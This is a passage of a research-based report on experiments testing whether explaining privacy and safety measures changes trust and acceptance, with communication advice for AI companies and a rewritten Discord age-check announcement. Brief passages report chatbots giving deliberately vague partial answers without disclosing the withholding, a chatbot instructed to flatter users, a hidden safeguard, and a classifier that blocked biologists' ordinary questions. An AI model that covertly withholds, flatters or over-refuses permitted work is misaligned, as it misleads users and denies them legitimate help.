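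## Experiments: whether clearer explanation changes belief, acceptance or behaviour

A randomized experiment can separate people who misunderstand an age check from people who object to it, which traffic figures cannot do. The findings depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Belief* is what people think the check does, accurately or not. *Acceptance* is what they say about it, such as whether they trust it or would agree to it. *Behavior* is what they do. Someone may learn that a face scan stays on the phone, dislike it as much as before, and take it anyway because all their friends use the service.

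In experiments so far, explanations have often changed people's beliefs when researchers made sure people read them. Explanations have changed acceptance much less reliably, and few experiments have measured behavior.

### Descriptions of differential privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied *differential privacy*, a method of adding random noise to data so that published statistics reveal very little about any one person. An algorithm *A* is differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in at most one person's entry, and any set of results *S*:

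Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The designer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give more privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's entry can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

In a *local* system, each person's device adds the noise before it sends anything. For example, a phone could send the true answer to "Do you earn more than $100,000?" if a coin lands heads and a random yes or no if it lands tails. If 30% of people earn that much, 40% of the answers sent will be yes (half of 30% plus half of 50%). An analyst can work back to the 30% without knowing whether any particular answer is true. In a *central* system, the organization collects the real answers and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who broke into a typical central system would get the real answers.

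Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and condensed them into six. Most of the originals omitted whether the system was local or central, so the six did too. The researchers then asked 1,208 American online workers to imagine that someone wanted their salary for a pay transparency project or their medical records for research. Each respondent read one of the six descriptions or none.

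The descriptions changed beliefs. The most effective one said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". Respondents shown it had 2.58 times the odds of thinking a hacker could not learn their information, which would raise a share of 30% to about 53%. Three other descriptions nearly doubled those odds.

But no description significantly changed how many people said they would share their data (odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48). The uncertainty was large. The 95% confidence interval for the "almost no risk" description ran from 0.89 to 2.12, so the survey did not rule out a useful increase.

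Changed beliefs were also not always more accurate, because the same sentence could correct one reader's mistake and mislead another. A reader who concluded that hackers could not get their data would be right about a local system but wrong about a typical central one.

A companion survey of 1,216 people suggests that higher expectations did not lead to more sharing because people worried about different leaks. About 60% cared whether the organization's data could reach third parties, and 40% cared whether police with a court order could get it. Among those who cared about hackers, being told there was no such risk nearly tripled the odds of agreeing to share, compared with being told the risk was high. Information about a risk people care about can therefore affect acceptance, but a general description may well address a risk the reader never worried about.

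An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues, which Cummings and colleagues discuss, did find that promising differential privacy made people more willing to share. Its descriptions were longer than those in the later survey, and it excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice. It therefore measured the effect on people who understood the explanation, whereas the later survey tested the kind of one- or two-sentence description that people actually encounter.

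### Messages about encryption

Akgul, Bai and colleagues tested the same kind of explanation first in a survey and then in a working app (*Evaluating In-Workflow Messages for Improving Mental Models of End-to-End Encryption*).

The survey covered 461 people with little knowledge of encryption. They used a five-point scale to rate what six kinds of adversary could do to messages on an invented app called TextLight, then read one of nine texts and answered again. Eight of the texts explained end-to-end encryption, and the ninth, a control, described the app without mentioning privacy.

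Compared with the control, the longest explanation reduced by about one point the belief that the company's employees or a government agency could intercept messages. It raised by about two-thirds of a point the belief that someone who had put malware on the phone could do so. Both changes made people's beliefs more accurate, because encryption stops the first two threats but not the third.

The researchers then put short messages of this kind into a modified version of the Signal messaging app. For about three weeks, 32 people used a version with the messages and 29 used one without. Those in the first group saw an average of 19 messages each, but their beliefs did not improve significantly.

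The only significant difference was that people who had seen the messages were less likely to realize that company employees could tell when they had sent something. This is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers made 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level chance alone would produce about one significant result. The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large effect, so it doesn't show that the messages were useless.

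Interviews with 19 participants suggest that the result was disappointing because many people paid little attention to the messages. Four said they had ignored them, and another seven gave answers suggesting that they had stopped paying attention. Eight thought there had been only one message, when there were five. The researchers had planned to show some messages full-screen, but dropped the plan when people in a pilot test found it annoying.

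WhatsApp's encryption notices also seem to have done little to improve users' understanding. *In Encryption We Don't Trust* compared interviews from 2015 and 2017, before and after the company introduced end-to-end encryption. Despite the notices and heavy press coverage, only a few participants understood what encryption implied, and participants generally believed that no technical measure could stop a skilled attacker. Better presentation may not be enough to change such views. *Make the Voodoo Box Go Bleep Bloop* (2025) cites a comparison of six ways to show security in messaging apps, which found that plain text worked well enough but people's prior expectations mattered more.

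### How much to explain

A student with an unexpectedly low grade is in a similar position to an adult mistaken for a teenager by an age check. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied 103 students grading one another's essays in an online course. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly gave each student one of three explanations with the final grade, then asked about their understanding of the process, its fairness, its accuracy and their trust in the other graders. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

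| What the student saw with the grade | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it came from their peers | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How and why the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students given only the bare statement, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the rest. Explaining the method closed that gap, but adding the original grades reopened it. Kizilcec concluded that designers should give neither too little nor too much information.

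The experiment better supports a conclusion about showing students the marks than one about explaining the method at greater length. The last version added the marks themselves, which may have reminded disappointed students of their grievance, and a longer account of the method might not have had that effect. The gap in trust between disappointed students and those who got roughly the grade they expected also closed partly because trust was lower in the second group, although that difference may be due to chance in groups this small. Averaged over all the students, the amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

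### Explained removals on Reddit

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) examined real decisions on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteer moderators, only some of whom give a reason, remove many posts. It surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. 37% did not understand why their post had been removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

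A related study of 32 million posts, whose abstract appears in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, found that explanations often taught users the community's norms. The effects may reach other users too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) measured behavior, which most studies in this field do not. It used 85.5 million posts to compare similar users, and found that those who had seen moderators explain the removal of someone else's post went on to post more.

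None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators probably explain removals more often to people who made honest mistakes than to spammers, and people who made honest mistakes were more likely to return and follow the rules anyway. Reddit also does not automatically tell people about removals, so some users who got no explanation had to find out for themselves that their post was gone. An explained removal therefore gives the user both a reason and notice of the removal. *Who, Why, and How*, a newer study of 11.8 million moderation events, argues that earlier research treated moderation as uniform and overlooked who acts, for what violation and in what words.

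### The wording of chatbot refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 Americans each rate eight chatbot answers, 3,840 in all. They gave participants a harmless or harmful motive for each question. For instance, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic, or gave *partial compliance*, meaning general information without useful details.

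All four alternatives got worse ratings than a full answer, and flat refusal did worst. Partial compliance did best of the four. It lowered participants' satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and other favorable ratings less than half as much as flat refusal did.

This result is uncomfortable because a partially compliant answer, as the researchers defined it, "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld. Participants even rated it as more transparent than a flat refusal, which is at least open about being a refusal. Acceptance rose here because the chatbot was less open about withholding information. Participants gave their ratings immediately and had no chance to find out later what the chatbot had kept back, as AI researchers did with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

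Participants' ratings hardly depended on the motive they were assigned, and they preferred a full answer even when playing someone with bad intentions. Ratings of a refusal are therefore a poor guide to whether the chatbot should have refused.

Giving a reason for a chatbot's refusal to answer seems to help most when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a chatbot's responses to 18 factual questions. The responses included true answers, false answers and zero, two or four refusals. Some participants saw refusals that gave a reason, such as conflicting information, and others saw refusals without one.

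When the chatbot refused twice, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 1-to-5 scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Reasons made no significant difference to participants' overall opinion of the chatbot, which was about the same even when it never refused.

People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

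These refusals were about missing knowledge, and safety refusals may be different. If the pattern carries over, explanations will be least helpful to the people a filter affects most, such as the biologists whose ordinary work kept triggering Claude's classifier.

### Labels on AI content

Telling people that something involved AI usually makes them trust it less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, that found this effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that it occurred whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose may not prevent the loss of trust.

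Readers may distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" partly because they misunderstand the label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole article without supervision. If they were right, a more precise label should reduce the loss of trust.

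Giving a reason seems to help somewhat. *Unspectacular Feed* reports a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

Labels also affect how people judge the content around them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described them as human-written or AI-written. The AI description lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of the two. Similarly, when only some disputed posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and this mistaken inference persists even after researchers explain how the labeling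 works.

Other warnings lower trust without clearly changing anything else. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some people saw no banner. The others saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement about the harm this does.

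The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The shorter warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations (*d* = 0.18), which would put the average warned person at about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. But neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more. For people's sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The longer warning's effect on the intention to make amends was negligible by this criterion, but the study did not check who actually apologized.

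### When less trust is the right result

Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot that the researchers had designed to flatter them, so lower trust was a more accurate judgment. A company would be wrong to count it as a failure of communication. It would also be wrong to do so when an honest description of a safety measure with serious faults lowers trust in that measure.

To find out whether an explanation improves people's judgment, researchers need to test it on something that deserves trust and on something that doesn't. For example, they could use two invented age checks, one that deletes the user's picture immediately and one that keeps it for a month.

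| | Accept the check that deletes the picture | Accept the check that keeps it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an accurate explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After it | 75% | 30% | 52.5% |

Average acceptance falls, but people can now tell the two checks apart. An operator that counted only completed checks would conclude the explanation had backfired.

By this standard, the long encryption message worked well in the survey, since it reduced unfounded worry and increased well-founded worry. The "AI-generated" label on headlines worked badly, because it made true headlines less believable as well as false ones. The descriptions of differential privacy could not meet the standard, since they were the same for safe and less safe systems. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that many label experiments use only human-made items. Such experiments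 can measure how much a label lowers trust, but not whether it helps people judge what they are looking at.

### What laboratory studies leave out

Akgul and colleagues invented the name TextLight to keep participants' opinions of real companies from affecting their answers. That was sensible for a study of what a message teaches, but it also removed most of the distrust that a real company would face. *Peeking Into the Black Box* (2021) found that people judged the security of encryption partly by how much they trusted the provider. After the leak of users' IDs, a sentence about deleting documents would probably be less convincing from Discord than from TextLight.

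Participants also tend to hear only one side, whereas real users see the company's explanation along with hostile headlines and their friends' opinions. The German survey on scanning included a few lines of criticism, which barely changed people's answers, but those lines were a weak substitute for what real users see.

A refusal also has no real consequences in a survey. The people who declined to share their imaginary medical records lost nothing, and Nahar and colleagues' participants did not need the answers that the chatbot refused to give. Someone who must pass an age check to keep using an account has to comply, evade the check or stop using the account. Many may comply but resent it, so a high completion rate is weak evidence of acceptance when people cannot refuse without losing access.

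Discord's relaunch in September had the past breach and hostile press that laboratories lack, but no comparison group.

### What a decisive field trial would need

A service introducing a new measure, such as a facial age check that runs on the user's phone, could run an experiment under real conditions with a comparison group. Every user would face the same check, but the service would randomly vary four things around it, each aimed at one source of opposition.

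| What the service varies | Source of opposition |
|---|---|
| An accurate account of what the check does and how it fails, or an equally long and friendly notice without those facts | False belief |
| The results of an independent audit, shown or not shown | Distrust |
| A contract term that forbids other uses of the check, included or not | Fear of later uses |
| A way to decline the check and keep most of the service, offered or not | Informed disagreement |

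The audit and the contract term would have to be real, since inventing them would deceive users. If false belief is the main obstacle, the accurate explanation should have the largest effect. If people still avoid the check after the explanation corrects their beliefs, but accept it when offered the contract term, they were mostly worried about later uses.

Users talk to one another, so the service should assign whole communities instead of individuals to each version. This requires a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, each side of the comparison needs about this many people:

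n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting an increase from 60% to 63% would take about 4,100 people on each side of the trial. Assigning whole communities of *m* members, instead of individuals, multiplies that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike members of the same community are. With 100 members per community and ρ = 0.02, the trial would need about 12,300 people on each side. A large service has enough users for this, whereas Akgul and colleagues' app trial had 61 participants.

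To measure belief, the service would give users a short quiz some weeks later on the check's weaknesses as well as its protections. Only a random sample should take it, because the quiz itself makes people think about the subject. To measure acceptance, the service could ask the same sample whether they would keep the check if the decision were theirs. For behavior, it would record completed and abandoned checks, complaints, attempts at evasion and closed accounts over several months. It should also record how many minors get through, in case the explanation teaches them how. The results have to include everyone assigned to a version, even those who never read the explanation.

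The trial could then estimate how much correcting a false belief affects completion. Suppose the accurate account corrects a false belief in 20% of users and raises completion by two percentage points overall. If it works only by correcting that belief, it raised completion by 0.02 / 0.20, or 10 percentage points, among the users whose belief it corrected. A reassuring tone could also raise completion, so the comparison notice has to be equally friendly.

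The service cannot control what the press writes, but it can introduce the explanation in different communities at different times. A critical story would then reach some users before the explanation and others after it. Running the same trial at several services, some with a recent breach and some without, would suggest how much a company's history matters.

Even a trial this thorough would measure only what users do, while managers decide whether to keep the check. To connect the two, the service would have to commit in advance to a rule, such as withdrawing the check if more than 5% of users close their accounts. If 6% of users leave when they don't receive the accurate explanation and 4% leave when they do, misunderstanding would have caused the check's withdrawal and the explanation would have prevented it. If the figures are 6% and 5.5%, some users did misunderstand the check, but correcting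 them would not have prevented its withdrawal.

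## Guidance and practice: how AI companies should explain measures that have costs

A company usually has to explain an age check before anyone can test the explanation in a field trial. Risk communication researchers have tested ways of explaining vaccines, nuclear power and official statistics. Their advice is the best available starting point, although applying it to chatbots and age checks takes some guesswork.

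### Find out what people already believe

In the 1970s, companies promoting nuclear power and genetic technologies believed the public didn't understand the technology, and they asked the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues for help. Fischhoff told Fiona Fleck in *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020) that people commonly blame their audience when their message fails. His group found that almost everything the public needed to know could be explained in plain terms, but experts had to listen to people first and then test their drafts to find those terms.

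The simplest test, which costs almost nothing, is to ask a varied group of people to read a draft and say whatever comes into their minds. Fischhoff says this always turns up surprises. If a share *q* of readers would misread an announcement in the same way, the chance that at least one of *n* test readers does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With ten readers, a mistake that 20% of people would make turns up 89% of the time, and one that 5% would make turns up 40%. Ten test readers would therefore probably have revealed the misreading of Discord's February announcement, which many people took to mean a face scan for everyone.

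A European food safety report, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, draws on Fischhoff's work and suggests choosing what to include by comparing the decisions people face with what they currently believe. A Discord user has to decide whether to take a check, and which kind, or do without some features. That decision depends heavily on what happens to an ID scan and little on the company's commitment to safety. The report also warns that people reject facts they think were filtered to manipulate them, and that too many badly chosen facts put readers off.

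Some people do complain of missing facts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical, and most of those thought it had left out important information, such as harms and uncertainties. These are people's own explanations, so they are weak evidence that fuller information would have prevented the increase in skepticism.

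### Five rules and a test of them

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, proposed rules for experts who want to inform people's decisions. An AI company could apply them to a safety measure as follows:

1. Inform people instead of trying to persuade them. The company explains what the check does before arguing that users should accept it.
2. Offer balance, but not false balance. It states the costs along with the benefits, and doesn't make a weak objection look as strong as a well-supported one.
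3. Disclose uncertainties. It gives error rates as ranges.
4. State the quality of the evidence. It tells users whether an error rate comes from its own tests or from an outside laboratory.
5. Inoculate people against misinformation. It corrects likely mistakes in advance. Anthropic, for example, could have said in its first watermark notice that the watermark added no hidden characters.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). They took official texts encouraging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine or support a new nuclear power plant, and rewrote each to follow the rules. British adults then read either the original persuasive text or the balanced rewrite.

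For the vaccine, readers trusted the two texts about equally. For the power plant, they trusted the balanced text slightly more, at 4.92 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.70. In both cases, people who began with negative or neutral views trusted the balanced text more. These are the people a company facing a protest most needs to reach. However, readers of the persuasive text about nuclear power supported the new plant more than readers of the balanced one did, even though they trusted their text less. The researchers had not asked about the plant beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced text had lowered it.

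Each balanced text followed all five rules, so the experiment cannot show which rules helped. The texts also did not name a source. Discord would be writing under its own name after a leak of its users' IDs, so readers might give it much less credit for balance.

An AI company has usually decided to launch a measure before explaining it, so it isn't a neutral adviser. It can still give the full information first and then argue openly for its decision. Kerr and colleagues mention this combination but did not test it.

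### Numbers, ranges and vague warnings

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

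Across the first four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average reader at about the 44th percentile of people who saw no range. The vague sentence reduced it by 0.55, or to about the 29th percentile. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence lowered it a little. In the fifth experiment, which used a live article on the BBC News website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less.

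Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Stating uncertainty never raised trust, whether or not the statement included a range. A company should therefore publish a range because it is accurate, and shouldn't expect users to trust it more for doing so.

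Readers can reasonably trust a number slightly less when they learn that it is uncertain. They may still misunderstand the range given for it. A European guide from 2019, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, notes that even researchers often misinterpret confidence intervals.

### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Stating uncertainty may help most when bad news follows. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other heard a range of 50% to 70% and the reason nobody could be more precise. Both groups then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

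The two groups trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell more in the group that had heard the confident version. The average person in that group then trusted the official about as much as someone at the 37th percentile of the other group. The cautious version limited the loss of trust even though the 40% figure was outside its range. But the announcements also differed in other ways, since the confident official promised that the vaccine would drive down infections and end restrictions, while the cautious one only hoped it would.

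Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the effect of giving a range more carefully, with 2,165 people. Everyone saw the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, and some also saw a range around it. Everyone later saw an update at the bad end of that range. After disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had not. After bad news about side effects, the difference was similar but not quite statistically significant. Most safety measures resemble the side-effects case, since users worry about rare harms.

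Being frank about a product's faults is harder than giving a range, because it can make people reject the product. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Petersen and colleagues found that transparency about a vaccine's negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust", in the words of their paper's title. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out, though, that frankness reduced acceptance barely more than vague reassurance did.

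Discord took this risk on February 9, when it promised that video selfies never left the device but did not mention its recent test with Persona. A sentence about the test would have made the announcement less reassuring, but it would have left reporters less to expose later.

### What AI companies disclose now

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These rules help users tell a deliberate refusal from a mistake, and so decide whether to object to the policy or report a fault. But a biologist can't learn from them that a separate classifier is blocking almost all biology questions, or how often that classifier is wrong.

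System cards contain far more about testing than announcements do, but few customers will read hundreds of pages to find something like Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A sensible rule would be to disclose in the announcement anything that changes the answers customers get, and use the system card for the details.

An on-screen notice when a filter acts is the explanation most likely to reach the people affected. Codex shows one when it reroutes a request, whereas ChatGPT at first identified the substitute model only if the user asked. In a good notice, the company would tell the user what happened, which kind of rule caused it, whether the company blocks such requests on purpose and what the user can do next. The notice should appear only when the filter acts, because people soon ignore messages they see all the time.

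People who appeal an age check need to be able to use a different method. In February, Discord wrote that users could appeal their age group "by retrying the process". But if a face estimate misclassifies a 22-year-old as a minor, repeating it will probably give the same result. Companies could also publish how many people appeal and how often they succeed. These figures would show whether appealing is worthwhile, though they would not give the error rate, because many people with a wrong result never appeal.

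Outside audits are most useful where people learn little from a company's own averages, such as the share of all Claude sessions that involve a switch. An auditor could run ordinary requests from several professions through the filters and publish a rate for each profession.

A company has to consult people while it can still change the measure. Discord's February announcement also invited teenagers to join a council of 10 to 12 members that would inform future features. Applications were open until May 1, but the new settings were due in early March, so the council could not have advised on them. Discord later wrote that it had known the launch would be controversial. In that case, it could have shown a draft to some of the adults who would have to prove their age.

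### Promises that outsiders can check

Clearer wording does little to persuade someone who thinks a company may be lying, because a dishonest company can write just as clearly. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a company deletes ID scans. If every company that deletes them promises to, and so do 95% of those that don't, the promise should raise her estimate only to 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. If an auditor would pass 95% of the companies that delete the scans and only 10% of those that keep them, a pass should raise her estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

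Apple built a cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, so that outsiders could check some of its promises. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The servers have to read a request in order to answer it, so Apple cannot use end-to-end encryption to keep the contents from them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that outsiders generally cannot verify an ordinary cloud company's promise not to record such requests, and that a later software update could start recording them without anyone outside noticing. Apple's design works roughly like this:

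1. Apple records a digital fingerprint of all the software on the servers in a public log. It can add entries but can't remove one without detection.
2. Before sending a request, the phone has the server prove cryptographically which software it is running.
3. If the software matches an entry in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. If not, the phone sends nothing.
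4. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect.

Suppose someone at Apple adds code that saves people's requests. Phones won't use the new version unless Apple adds it to the log, where researchers can find the code. Willison (2024) considered this combination of technical enforcement and openness the most impressive part of the design. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

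The check has limits. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so people may use it before researchers have seen it. Apple also writes the phone software that checks whether a server can be trusted. Most users can't inspect any of this and have to rely on researchers. Researchers are easier to believe than Apple, though, because many of them work independently and have a reason to find faults, while Apple has a reason to deny them.

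A checkable promise can also be narrower than it sounds. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that Apple's promise to keep no data can hold when a model only answers requests, but not if Apple also trains models on those requests, because a trained model retains some of its training data. When Apple extended the service to Google's data centers in 2026, its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said that the service there would move gradually toward the full protections over a summer preview, so users did not have every protection from the first day.

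Outsiders can test a company's promises about some safety measures more easily than others. Researchers can record what Discord's app sends while it estimates a user's age from a video of their face, and look for evidence that the video has left the phone, but they cannot easily confirm that a vendor has deleted an ID from its servers. A company that expects distrust should therefore prefer methods that let outsiders test its promises, even if another method is slightly more convenient.

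Checking also slightly eases the fear that a system will later be used for something else. Apple could still release a version that keeps people's data, or a government could order it to, but the change would be much harder to hide.

### Discord's February announcement, rewritten

Discord began its original announcement with its commitment to safety and then said that users "may be required to engage in an age assurance process". It did not say what people who declined would keep, or how often the checks would be wrong. A better version might read as follows, with letters in place of figures that Discord had not published.

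> From early March, only people Discord has identified as adults will be able to open age-restricted servers and channels, unblur sensitive images, speak on stage or change certain safety settings. If you never do these things, you will not have to prove your age. Discord's software will try to recognize adults from account information, such as the account's age, whether it has a payment method, the kinds of servers it has joined and general patterns of activity, but not from the content of your messages. Discord expects the software to recognize A% of the adults who want these features. The rest can choose a face estimate or an ID check. In the UK and Australia, the law may not let Discord rely on this software, so every adult who wants these features must take a check. The face estimate runs on your device, and the video stays there. A test with the vendor Persona in the UK in January did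 not meet this standard. An ID goes to an outside vendor, which tells Discord your age and deletes the ID, usually immediately and always within B days. In 2025, attackers reached IDs and other sensitive information from about 70,000 users through a customer support contractor, which has no part in these checks. In tests, Discord's software put C% of adults in the teen group and D% of teenagers in the adult group. Face estimates are least reliable for people close to 18. If your result is wrong, you can try another method in My Account. If you decline a check, you keep your account, friends, messages, voice chat and all servers that are not age-restricted. Discord will not use the checks to target advertisements. It will ask for your consent before using them for any new purpose or sending new kinds of data off your device. If a law forces such a change, Discord will name the law and tell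 you before the change takes effect.

This version is less than half as long as the original, even though it includes the breach and the test with Persona. Discord may not have known all the missing figures in February. After the delay, AppleInsider reported that Discord had given no accuracy figures or error margins for its age estimates. In September, Discord said only that "a small percent" of accounts would be put in the wrong group.

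A modest test would have given Discord a number to publish. If its software misplaced 60 of 2,000 known adults, the error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000), or about 2.3% to 3.7%

That range covers only random sampling error. If the 2,000 adults were all long-standing users, the rate for new accounts could be much higher.

The figures also depend on one another. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, the software assigns an age group only when its confidence is high. That threshold affects both A and D, so publishing A without D could make the system look better than it is.

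Biometric Update noted that people often confuse checking someone's age with checking their identity. The rewritten version distinguishes the two by listing what each company receives. But people who confuse them are partly right, because an ID check does reveal the user's identity to the vendor.

The final paragraph about consent promises more than Discord did, and someone at the company would have had to agree to it. If Discord was unwilling to make that promise, users had a good reason to fear later uses, and better wording could not have removed that reason.

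### Attackers, headlines and legal duties

Publishing some details of a measure can help people evade it. Anyone who knew that Apple's scanner would report nothing below 30 matches could have kept 29 illegal images without being reported. Apple still published the threshold, which outsiders needed to check its claim about false reports. A company can usually publish what a measure is for, what happens to people it flags, how often it is wrong and how to appeal. It can give auditors the exact signals and thresholds in confidence. Keeping a measure's existence secret is much harder to defend than withholding these details, because people who don't know about the measure cannot appeal or choose another product.

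When a company publishes test results, people will quote the alarming part without the conditions, as happened with Claude Opus 4. The company should put the condition and the result in the same short sentence, with the condition first. It can test that sentence by asking several people to read it and explain it to someone else, then revise it if they leave out the condition. Omitting the result would avoid the bad headline for a while, but the vaccine experiments suggest that people react worse when they learn of a problem after a confident announcement.

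When a company adopts a measure because of a law, it should say which parts the law requires and which are its own choice. In September, Discord wrote that age-check laws were spreading and that it was launching its own approach "rather than waiting to be told how to do it". Outside the countries with such laws, the checks were Discord's decision, and users could reasonably blame Discord for them. Where the law leaves no choice, asking users to "agree" is misleading. Naming the law would be more useful, because people who object would know which government to complain to.

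### Which advice has been tested

| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Give a range along with a number | Tested in several large experiments, with little or no loss of trust in the source |
| Avoid vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty" | Tested, and they lower trust in the number more than a range does |
| State costs, benefits and evidence quality, and correct likely mistakes | Tested only as a package, which skeptical readers trusted more |
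| Admit uncertainty before bad news arrives | Tested in two online experiments with imaginary vaccines |
| Try drafts on readers first | Professional judgment, based on long experience |
| Let outsiders check promises | Judgment, based on the logic of evidence |
| Put test conditions before results, and separate legal duties from choices | Judgment |

Even the tested advice comes mostly from surveys about vaccines or statistics, so it may work less well for a company with a poor reputation or for users who could lose an account.

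### Selling a bad measure

One objection to this advice is that a company could use it to win acceptance for a measure it ought to drop. In the nuclear power experiment, the persuasive text attracted more support even though readers trusted it less, so a company that cares only about how many people complete an age check may prefer persuasion. It might also copy the tone of a balanced text, admit a few minor faults and hope that skeptical readers will trust the rest.

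Following this advice properly makes a bad measure harder to promote. An announcement that states the error rate, where the data goes and what happens to people who decline also gives opponents their best evidence against the measure. Fewer people should accept a bad measure, so the company should judge its explanation by whether readers can answer questions about the drawbacks as well as the benefits, not by the completion rate.

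This reply only partly answers the objection, because the company still chooses which drawbacks to measure. It can report how often a filter blocks harmless requests without ever asking whether the filter is needed. It can also describe its age check accurately but leave out a more private method it rejected as too expensive. Auditors can catch false figures, but they will miss an unexamined alternative unless someone asks them to look for it. Users and outside experts can raise such alternatives if the company consults them before choosing a design.
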